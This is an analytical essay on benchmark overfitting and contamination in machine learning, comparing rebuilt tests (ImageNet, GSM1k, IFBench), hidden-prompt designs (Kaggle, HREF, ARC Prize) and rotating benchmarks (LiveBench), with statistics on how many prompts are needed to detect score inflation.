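Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reuse had inflated image recognition scores in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had competed for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedures to build new tests of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took photographs of a similar age from Flickr, the original source, and had crowdworkers check them under the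 original instructions.

Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. But the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, the 21st stayed 21st, and AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed 64th.

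Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old images, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and sampling error. Sampling error was only about one point. To separate the other two, they compared the drop across models. If overfitting had caused it, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because they had been tuned more on the old images. They lost slightly less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.11 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

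Slopes above 1 overstate how well progress carried over, because scores close to 100% have little room to rise on the easier old test. On the log-odds scale, the gap between AlexNet and the best model was 1.32 on the old images and 1.20 on the new ones, so 91% of the progress carried over. Between the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 models that the paper lists, 88% did. Overfitting could explain the shortfall of about a tenth, but so could a wider spread of difficulty among the new images, which also brings scores closer together in a simple model by Recht and colleagues.

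The experiment also shows how easily a rebuilt test can become harder by accident. Crowdworkers had selected the images they thought belonged to a category, and some images were selected by more workers than others. Recht and colleagues assembled three ImageNet tests from the same pool, which differed in the average share of workers who had selected each image.

| Average share of crowdworkers who selected the images | Average change in accuracy from the original test (points) |
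| --- | --- |
| 73% | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 93% | +2.1 |

All three tests contained correctly labelled pictures, yet accuracy varied by 14 points, so a difference in difficulty could easily explain the whole drop. The main results come from the first test, because annotators' average agreement with its labels was closest to the 71% for the original images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would make the scores too high but leave the rankings intact.

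### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle's contests avoid the problem of matching difficulty. The organisers split the test examples, usually at random, into a public and a private part, and hide the answers to both. Entrants submit predictions for every example without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. A random split makes the two parts equally difficult, so a public score that is consistently higher than the private one indicates adaptive overfitting.

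Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference was between −2 and +2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. One contest had 35,247 submissions and still showed no sign of large overfitting.

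There were some exceptions among the top 10% of submissions, whose entrants had presumably tuned most. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, public scores in this group were about one point too high. Statistical tests also found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But some of these contests had hundreds of thousands of test examples, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant.

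Five contests had larger gaps. One had a faulty split between public and private parts, three had small test sets, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these contests as outliers, partly because in several of them the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. They suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. AlpacaEval has less than a tenth of that, so the small contests may be a better guide to it than the large ones.

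Individual entrants can overfit. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth on the private data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) argues that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, and shows contests where public and private scores diverged. Some of its examples are the contests with the largest average gaps, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

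MS MARCO, a benchmark for search engines, has had a similar check. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the leading system on 5,793 public queries would, on average, rank third or fourth on 45 private ones, depending on the measure. The drop might be due to overfitting, but with only 45 queries a leader could easily lose a few places by chance.

### GSM8K and GSM1k

GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The new problems match GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

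They also checked that the new GSM1k problems were no harder than the old GSM8K ones. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, although at least one of them could solve hardly any of the problems. If a model does worse on GSM1k, it is therefore unlikely to be because the problems are harder.

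The largest drop among the 63 models in the main comparison was eight points. The table gives accuracy in percent for six models under the standard prompt, which includes worked examples from GSM8K. The last column gives the gap under a prompt with other examples and a slightly different answer format. All gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with the other prompt |
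| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frontier models showed minimal signs of overfitting. Their conclusion is broadly convincing, but the estimates for single models depend a lot on the prompt, as the last two rows show. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, probably because the scoring program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Among 63 models, chance alone could also produce a gap of three or four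 points for at least one.

Training on the test problems seems to explain only part of the overfitting. If a model has seen a problem in training, it usually assigns that problem's text a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between this probability and the size of the gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the GSM8K problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which may have passed on information about correct solutions even if the problems never appeared in the training data. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

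Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also overfit by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark or by choosing checkpoints on benchmark scores. Both practices are common in preference tuning, and searching the training data for exact copies of test prompts would reveal neither.

By June 2024 reported scores for top models exceeded 95% on GSM8K, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM-Symbolic, which varies GSM8K problems using templates, and research that found overfitting on AIME 2024, a small set of competition mathematics problems. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training and that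 many of the audited tasks had faulty tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval uses short programs to check whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit or required keywords. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). Many developers create training data for this skill. Pyatkin and colleagues note that Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model describes training prompts that use IFEval's own types of constraint.

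Pyatkin and colleagues built a test called IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that are not in IFEval. They took the underlying requests from unreleased chatbot conversations. Many models score above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of 2025 such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints.

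The difference between the two scores doesn't establish this, because the new constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They didn't compare human success rates on the two tests, although Zhang and colleagues had done so for arithmetic. Pyatkin and colleagues' results for versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, show why the size of the gap is a poor measure of overfitting. The table gives scores in percent.

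| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Final released model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version trained further on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The last version was trained on all 25 of IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none of them from IFBench, with a program rewarding each answer that met its constraints. Despite this direct training on IFEval's constraints, the gap between its IFEval and IFBench scores is 48 points, slightly smaller than the first version's 52. On the log-odds scale, the extra training raised the IFEval score by 1.01 and the IFBench score by 0.86, so about 84% of the gain carried over to unfamiliar constraints. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from IFBench's questions being harder.

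Other experiments in the paper give better evidence of overfitting. In one, Pyatkin and colleagues compared two training methods, starting from the same DPO version and using the same prompts. Reinforcement learning reached 89.7% on IFEval and 30.6% on IFBench, while further training with DPO reached 79.7% and 29.3%. The ten-point lead on IFEval shrank to 1.3 points on IFBench. If the lead had carried over fully on the log-odds scale, the reinforcement learning model would have scored about 48% on IFBench. With 300 prompts, sampling error is a few points, too little to explain the shortfall. Harder questions can't explain it either, because both models were tested on both sets.

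Pyatkin and colleagues also varied how many of IFEval's constraint types appeared in training. Models trained on more of them did better on IFEval, but their IFBench scores changed less. The range of numbers in a constraint also mattered. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse with limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the 1 to 20 range. Both results show that models can overfit to a test without training on copies of its prompts.

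Training that improves a model's performance on new constraints can still make it worse in other ways. The extra training cut the model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from before the training higher on how well they dealt with the request itself, leaving the constraint aside. One trained model answered a question about flower prices by repeating the required keywords over and over. Adding a reward for general answer quality brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6%, but the IFBench score fell to 30%.

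Researchers still use both tests. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for instance, reports the two scores side by side. This is sensible if readers compare how much each score improves rather than how far apart the scores are.

### Why AlpacaEval may be less robust

Kaggle's entrants had very little to overfit to, because they saw only one number per submission and the site limited how often they could submit. AlpacaEval's prompts and baseline answers are public, and any developer can pay for the judge's verdict on each answer. Developers can therefore see which answers win without needing hundreds of submissions and a majority vote.

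Suppose ten versions of a model each have an independent 50% chance of winning on every prompt. The chance that all ten lose on a given prompt is 1 in 1,024, so the developer would have a winning answer to nearly all of the 805 prompts and could train a model on those answers. Real versions of one model tend to win on the same prompts, so ten would cover fewer, but the developer could generate more answers. The Ladder couldn't prevent this, because developers can run the judge without going through a leaderboard.

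ImageNet is a closer parallel, since researchers could tune their models on its labelled test images. But they normally used similar methods and trained on the same fixed set of other images. Recht and colleagues suggest that this may have limited how far the models could adapt to the test. Developers of language models can instead choose training data that resembles the test.

ImageNet and most Kaggle contests also differ from AlpacaEval because they compare predictions with known answers, so no judge shift can occur. Unchanged rankings on a rebuilt AlpacaEval would rule out a prompt shift but not a judge shift.

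The arithmetic results give a rough idea of how large a prompt shift might be. Math-Shepherd had the largest standard-prompt gap of the models in the table above, at 0.44 on the log-odds scale. When Meng and colleagues tuned Gemma-2-9B-it, its gain on AlpacaEval exceeded its gain on Chatbot Arena by 0.78. Chat prompts differ from arithmetic problems, and the overlap between Gemma's training prompts and the test was probably small. But if the shift for chat prompts is similar in size to the arithmetic one, it would account for only part of that excess, and the judge would account for much of the rest.

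A rebuilt AlpacaEval could measure the prompt shift directly by scoring a tuned model and its original on the 805 old prompts and 805 new ones. Harder new prompts should lower both models' scores by about the same amount on the log-odds scale, while overfitting would make the tuned model's score fall further. For two models with win rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference between their losses is about 2.5 points, so the test could detect a prompt shift of five points. The judge's verdicts would cost less than $40, but good new prompts would cost much more if people had to write and check them from scratch. Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000 for GSM1k, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set.

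## HREF and Tülu 3: keeping the prompts private

Rebuilding a public test after developers have tuned models on it is expensive, and the new questions may be harder than the old ones. An organiser can avoid much of this by holding prompts back from the start. In late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI set aside a group of tests while building its Tülu 3 chat models and didn't look at the scores until the end. It also released HREF, a chat test with a small public prompt set for development and a much larger hidden one.

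### Tülu 3's two test suites

The Tülu 3 models start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training them with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The team chose the data, algorithms and settings using a development suite of 12 tests, including AlpacaEval with its LC win rate. An unseen suite of seven other tests covered the same skills, apart from safety. HREF was the general chat test in the unseen suite and the counterpart to AlpacaEval.

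Any developer can easily adopt this rule, but outsiders can't check whether anyone looked at the scores early. The rule also works only once, because whoever builds the next version will know how the last one did on the unseen tests. Most of these tests are public, so the rule prevents developers from using them to select models but doesn't keep the test questions out of training data.

Lambert and colleagues therefore searched for test prompts in the public datasets they were considering for training. They counted a test prompt as overlapping with a training prompt if more than half of the test prompt's tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in the training prompt. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of any test, they treated it as contaminated and removed either the whole dataset or the matching items. Three datasets contained a large part of AlpacaEval.

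| Dataset | Share of AlpacaEval's prompts | Approximate number out of 805 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 46.5% | 374 |
| ShareGPT | 19.2% | 155 |
| Open Assistant 2 (English) | 18.3% | 147 |

The third overlap exists because 188 of AlpacaEval's prompts came from Open Assistant. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain real users' conversations with chat models, and some of those users were probably trying out well-known test prompts. A developer who trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M without checking for overlap would have unknowingly trained on nearly half of AlpacaEval. Tsai and colleagues had found only 13 of the 805 prompts word for word in UltraFeedback.

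The search can't match a prompt of fewer than eight tokens, and it misses paraphrases. Lambert and colleagues also tried comparing prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject. They left all three datasets out of training. But they did use 7,132 prompts from the original Open Assistant collection, so they trained Tülu 3 on the kind of request that makes up almost a quarter of AlpacaEval, even if the training data included none of the test prompts.

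### How HREF works

For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hired experts to write 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, such as brainstorming, summarising and reasoning over numerical data, and a reference answer to each. These make up the hidden set. The public development set has 430 instructions in eight of the categories. The baseline answers come from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, and the judge is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

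The scoring method depends on the category. In seven categories, the judge is given the human reference answer alongside the two model answers. In brainstorming and summarisation, it is given only the model answers. For open questions and fact checking, a program replaces the judge. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the model answer whose embedding is closer to that of the human answer wins.

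To choose these methods, Lyu and colleagues had four people judge each of 1,752 pairs of answers. They then measured how often each method, and the fourth person, agreed with the majority verdict of the other three. HREF's combination of methods agreed 69.4% of the time, and the fourth person 67.0%. The 69.4% is probably a little too high, because they used the same verdicts to pick the best method for each category. Using the judge with reference answers in every category gave 67.9% agreement. With about 160 pairs per category, some of the 1.5-point difference between this and HREF's combination is likely to be luck.

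HREF has no length correction. On pairs chosen so that longer and shorter answers were equally common, the judge with reference answers preferred the longer one only 1.4 points more often than the shorter one, so Lyu and colleagues decided that a correction was unnecessary. But they checked only the judge, not the embedding method. On open questions, always picking the shorter answer agreed with people 61.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the embedding method. The hidden scores suggest that the embedding method favours short answers. GPT4All 13B won 90.2% of the open questions, although its overall win rate was only 9.9%.

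The judge and the baseline are open-weight models, so the institute can run both on its own computers without sending the hidden prompts to anyone else. The judge needs at most four A100 GPUs. HREF launched in December 2024 with a live leaderboard for publicly available models.

### Tülu 3's scores on AlpacaEval and HREF

The table combines the AlpacaEval scores from Lambert and colleagues with the hidden-set HREF scores from Lyu and colleagues.

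| Model | AlpacaEval, LC win rate | HREF, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 12.4% | 17.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 33.5% | 33.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2% | 38.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | 49.6% | 42.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 33.4% | 49.8% |

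Most of Tülu 3's gain on AlpacaEval also appears on HREF. From supervised fine-tuning to the final model, the 8B version gained 1.31 logits on AlpacaEval and 0.86 on HREF, about two-thirds as much. The 70B version gained 1.02 on AlpacaEval and 0.86 on HREF, about 85% as much.

The HREF gain varies widely by task, though. The 8B model's win rate rose from 1.5% to 41.6% in brainstorming, but it fell from 87.7% to 58.8% on open questions and from 53.9% to 21.9% on numerical reasoning. DPO may have taught the model to write fuller answers, which would help with brainstorming but hurt wherever the reference is a short fact. AlpacaEval gives one score for all its prompts, so it would not show that the model improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

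At both sizes, Tülu 3 beats Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on AlpacaEval but loses to it on HREF. For the 8B models, the swing between the two tests is 0.75 logits. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the tests contain different kinds of instruction and that skill at some kinds doesn't carry over to others. They point out that the 70B Tülu model beat Llama in five of HREF's 11 categories.

Overfitting to AlpacaEval or a biased judge could also produce this reversal. HREF's judge, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, gave its own answers the highest hidden-set score of all 37 models. On the public development set it came fifth, behind Mistral Large and three GPT-4 models, so any bias towards its own answers is limited. The prompts, judge, baseline and length correction all differ between the two tests, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. An easy way to narrow this down would be to swap the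 judges, with HREF's judge scoring the models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo scoring them on HREF's 430 public ones. If the order of the models depends on the judge and not the prompts, overfitting to the prompt list isn't the main cause.

### What a private length-controlled test would need

The hidden prompts should come from the same source as the public ones. HREF's don't, because its development set comes from No Robots, an existing public dataset, while its hidden set was newly written. Mistral Large scored 60.3% on the public prompts and 47.6% on the hidden ones, a fall of 12.7 points, while Llama 3.1 70B fell by only 3.9. The difference is too large to be chance, but it could come from the mix of categories, the different writers or tuning on No Robots. Lyu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two sets, so the development set is a useful guide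 to the leaderboard, but the correlation doesn't help explain an individual model's gap.

A random split of one pool would solve this. It's too late to do that for AlpacaEval, because all 805 prompts and the five datasets they came from are public. A new test would need newly written prompts or unreleased conversations, which the operator would divide at random into public and hidden parts.

The organisation that runs a benchmark shouldn't also enter its own models. The Allen Institute runs HREF and enters Tülu 3, so outsiders have to trust that the people who train the models never see the hidden prompts. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, is closer to the kind of operator needed. It accepts donations from AI companies, but its testing policy requires it to disclose them and gives donors no access to hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a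 company can't take part in decisions about testing its models. Three outside academics review the policy, but they don't review each result.

The operator also has to limit how often developers submit models and how precisely it reports the scores. The Ladder is one way to do this. A simpler rule is to allow few submissions and round the scores, and the bound from Dwork and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each part helps. If a developer has seen k scores, each with V possible values, there are at most V^k different models they could build next. Putting that number into the bound gives, with 95% confidence, an error of at most

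ε = √( ln(40 · V^k) / 2n )

on n hidden prompts. With 4,360 prompts and scores to a tenth of a point, a model built after ten submissions could be overrated by up to 9.1 points. Rounding to whole points lowers this to 7.6, while also cutting the submissions from ten to three lowers it to 4.5. These are worst cases, and an honest developer would come nowhere near them, but they suggest that limiting submissions matters more than rounding.

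ARC Prize states that its tests are "not a development tool" and decides for itself which models to run. It accepts commercial models on its verified leaderboard only from companies whose interfaces earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers push such companies towards models that work in general. This limits exposure of the tests, but it also shuts out small developers. ARC Prize (2025) used a semi-private set for the live leaderboard of its 2025 contest and scored entries on a fully private set only once, after the contest closed.

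To compute length-controlled win rates on the hidden prompts, the operator would first have to run many models on them, because AlpacaEval's regression needs a difficulty number for every prompt. The operator could use only open-weight models, or drop the instruction term and lose some precision. It would also be sensible to fit one length coefficient to the public and hidden verdicts together, because with separate fits, an error in either coefficient could create a gap between the two scores even if the model were equally good on both sets.

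### Closed models and leaks through their providers

An operator can download an open-weight model and test it in private, but a closed model runs on its provider's servers, so every test sends the provider the prompts. Scoring a private set with AlpacaEval's judge would also send OpenAI every prompt, along with every competitor's answers. Lyu and colleagues add that hidden prompts could also leak indirectly, since developers often train on text produced by closed models.

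HREF avoids the risk by not testing closed models on its hidden prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo appear only in the results for the 430 public prompts, so the hidden-set leaderboard doesn't show how open models compare with closed ones.

ARC Prize accepts some risk to test closed models. It requires every provider to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, which bars the provider from keeping the tasks after answering them, and it turns off web search because a search query could reveal a task. It still calls the set "semi-private" because it expects limited leakage over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the contest, lists 120 tasks in this set for ARC-AGI-2. Another 120 tasks are fully private and never go to commercial providers.

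*QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture knowledge, protects its correct answers in a similar way. Anyone who runs it must use a judge on their own machines or one whose provider guarantees not to train on the inputs. The software stores the correct answers in encrypted files and decrypts them only in memory. Developers must also submit their model for testing on a hidden subset before they can join the leaderboard.

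Operators have to trust providers to keep these agreements, because they can't inspect the providers' logs. ARC Prize therefore watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If models usually do better on the public tasks and that gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This warning sign is reasonable but ambiguous, because the gap also has to narrow when models approach 100% on both sets, even without a leak.

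### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a model's true win rate is near 50% and each verdict is a win or a loss. The standard error of the gap between its public and private scores is

SE(gap) = √( 0.25/n_public + 0.25/n_private )

where the two n's are the numbers of prompts. A measured gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But a true gap of exactly that size would pass the threshold only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. To detect a gap 80% of the time (80% power), it has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a gap of three points and two sets of equal size, this means

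n = 0.5 · (2.80 / 0.03)² ≈ 4,360 prompts in each set.

The table gives the smallest gap that other designs would detect with the same power.

| Public prompts | Private prompts | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 (ARC-AGI-2) | 120 | 18.1 |
| 430 (HREF) | 4,258 | 7.1 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 805 | 7.0 |
| 805 | 4,360 | 5.4 |
| 805 | Unlimited | 4.9 |
| 4,360 | 4,360 | 3.0 |

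Comparing a model's win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 public prompts with its win rate on a private set can't reliably reveal a gap smaller than about 4.9 points, however large the private set is. An unlimited private set would give the model's true win rate exactly, but a model not tuned to the public prompts could still score a few points higher on them because they happened to suit it. Recording verdicts as probabilities would help somewhat. If their standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.5, all the gaps in the table would shrink by a fifth.

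The ARC-AGI-2 row shows how hard small sets are to use. ARC Prize verifies an outside submission only if its public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 are within three points of each other. The public evaluation set also has 120 tasks, according to eWeek. If the tasks were simple random draws, an honest system with a true score of 50% would exceed the three-point limit nearly two times in three. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the sets, which makes chance gaps smaller, but probably not small enough for such a tight limit. It allows gaps of 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, where the sets differ in difficulty.

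Lyu and colleagues tested HREF's size differently, by checking how many pairs of models it could tell apart. With fewer than 2,000 hidden prompts, about 90% of the pairs among 13 models differed significantly. Scores ranged from 5.1% for an early Open Assistant model to 47.6% for Mistral Large, so most pairs were easy to tell apart. The result is therefore little evidence of whether HREF can detect gaps of a few points.

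Comparing several models on the same prompts makes a test more sensitive. The operator runs the suspect model and some reference models on both sets, then subtracts the average gap of the reference models from the suspect's gap. If the private prompts are harder for everyone, the difference in difficulty cancels. So does part of the luck, because models tend to find the same prompts hard. If any two models' verdicts have a correlation of r and there are m reference models, the standard error is multiplied by

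√( (1 − r) · (1 + 1/m) ).

With r = 0.5 and one reference model, the factor is 1, so the comparison removes differences in difficulty but is no more precise. With ten reference models, the factor falls to 0.74. The limit for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts then drops from 4.9 points to 3.7, and detecting a three-point gap takes about 2,400 prompts in each set instead of 4,360.

The reference models must not have been tuned on the public prompts, because any inflation that all the models share would cancel out along with the difficulty. Recht and colleagues faced the same limitation with ImageNet. Models released before the prompt list would be the safest choice, though they may be so weak that different prompts are hard for them.

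Judging 4,360 answers would cost about $54 at AlpacaEval's price, but the prompts would cost far more. At the roughly $150 Scale AI paid for each GSM1k problem, 4,360 prompts would cost about $650,000. Chat prompts should cost less because they don't need a single correct answer that several people have checked, and unreleased user conversations would cost even less.

### Errors, leaks and known judges

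The most common complaint about hidden prompts is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. For example, Lambert and colleagues report a 45.6% win rate on HREF for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while Lyu and colleagues report 49.8%. The two papers agree on the other three models they both compare, so something probably changed for this one model, but nobody outside the institute can rerun the test to find out what. Lyu and colleagues also describe a tie as half a win in one place and as a full win in others, but outsiders can check that in the public code.

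*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes that organisers keep the tasks sealed until they have scored every model, as the International Mathematical Olympiad does, then publish the tasks, code and logs so that anyone can verify the results. This fully answers the complaint, but each set of tasks can be used only once. A compromise that uses up fewer prompts is to publish a random part of the hidden set and keep the rest hidden. If 5% of the prompts are faulty, a published sample of 400 will estimate that rate to within about two percentage points.

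Private prompts also become less secret with use. Each test of a closed model could leak them, and developers can learn a little about them from each published score. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) uses each private set for only one round of testing. This is practical because a program builds the questions from newly published research papers, for example by asking a model to put passages in order. Chat prompts are harder to produce automatically, since they should resemble what people ask. ARC Prize instead releases a new version of its test roughly once a year.

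An operator can also measure the decay by keeping part of the hidden set in reserve. If new models do better on the prompts already in use than on the reserve, while old models do equally well on both, the used prompts have probably leaked. Given the sample sizes above, the operator would need thousands of reserve prompts to detect a leak that raises scores by three points.

Hiding the prompts doesn't stop developers from exploiting a judge's known weaknesses. The constant answer that scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval didn't depend on seeing the test prompts, so hiding them wouldn't have stopped it. HREF may be more exposed than AlpacaEval. Using a judge that anyone can download keeps the prompts private, but it also lets developers train against that judge as much as they like, without paying a provider or making submissions that the operator could notice. The hidden reference answers might make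 a crude trick fail, but a model that has learned the judge's general preferences would keep most of its advantage.

An operator could also keep the judge's identity secret, or change judges between rounds. People should still check a sample of the results, especially for models trained on a judge's preferences. At the rate Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers for *AlpacaFarm*, human verdicts on 400 hidden prompts would cost about $120 per model. That many verdicts is enough to catch a large false gain like the one in the AlpacaFarm experiments.

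## LiveBench: replacing the prompts on a schedule

AlpacaEval's prompts have always been public, and even private prompts gradually become less secret. An organiser can instead replace the prompts regularly, so that a developer who has tuned a model on one set soon faces another. LiveBench, which researchers at Abacus.AI, New York University and other institutions released in June 2024, does this. It needs neither a judge nor a length correction, because its questions have known answers. Rotating the prompts of a length-controlled (LC) test is harder, because every new set needs new baseline answers and difficulty estimates, and scores from different sets are not directly comparable.

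### Where LiveBench's questions come from

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 tasks in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Many tasks use material too recent for most models to have seen in training. In one, a program inserts common misspellings into the abstract of a new research paper, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. In others, the model unscrambles the plot summary of a recent film, converts tables from new datasets to another format, or summarises a recent *Guardian* article within limits such as a maximum length. The mathematics questions include school competition problems from the previous 11 months, with the wording and the order of the answers changed.

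Some tasks use logic puzzles generated by a program, which don't depend on recent events. The model might have to work out, for example, the hobby of one of three people standing in a line. Each puzzle is new, but a developer can generate thousands of similar ones for training. White and colleagues first called the benchmark "contamination-free" and later changed this to "contamination-limited", which is more accurate.

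### Scoring without a judge

LiveBench uses a program to compare each answer with the correct one and score it from 0 to 1, so a model can't gain by writing in a style that a judge likes. It averages the scores within each task, then across the tasks in each category, then across the six categories. White and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did much better on Arena-Hard, which used a GPT-4 model as its judge, than on LiveBench, and they attribute this to the judge's bias. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the comparison only suggests a bias.

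This kind of scoring restricts what LiveBench can test. White and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work for open-ended requests such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii, which are the kind AlpacaEval is designed to test. When a LiveBench task is to write a summary, the program checks only whether the model kept to the stated limits, so a poor summary of the right length can get full marks.

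Scoring programs can also produce errors. In June 2024 the maintainers withdrew a reasoning task because ambiguous answer parsing had produced misleading results, according to LiveBench (2024) on its GitHub page. New kinds of task may also need new scoring code. According to Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* page, an update to the questions could break its separate implementation of the test.

### The planned schedule and the public record

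The maintainers plan to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions every month, which would refresh the whole set about every six months. They publish new questions a month after they start using them, so a sixth of the set is always private. They mainly replace the oldest tasks and the ones that are easiest for current models, so a difficult task can stay in use for longer than six months. To limit the work, they keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and run each on about 200 questions a month.

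The updates have been slower than planned. White and colleagues report results for models from late November 2024, five months after the release, but had completed only two updates by then. The first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132. Replacing one-sixth of the questions each month, as planned, would have produced about 830 new ones in that time.

It is harder to tell what has happened since. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* page names an edition dated 25 April 2025 as the latest at the time of writing, while SourcePulse's *LiveBench* page gives 25 November 2024 as the latest edition with public questions. As of September 2026, the language questions that LiveBench publishes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had not changed since 7 April 2025. On the planned schedule, the maintainers would have replaced all of them nearly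 three times in those 17 months. The leaderboard has grown, however. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, analyses 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets in seven categories. The maintainers may still be replacing the language questions without publishing the new ones, which would protect the test better but prevent outsiders from checking that the questions are being replaced.

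### Scores before and after an update

White and colleagues compared the original edition with the two updates. The rank correlation between each edition and the next was above 0.997, and the average score of the models present in all three fell by about 1.2%. The high correlation is weak evidence about how the new questions rank models, because each update kept most of the old ones (about 910 in the first and 868 in the second).

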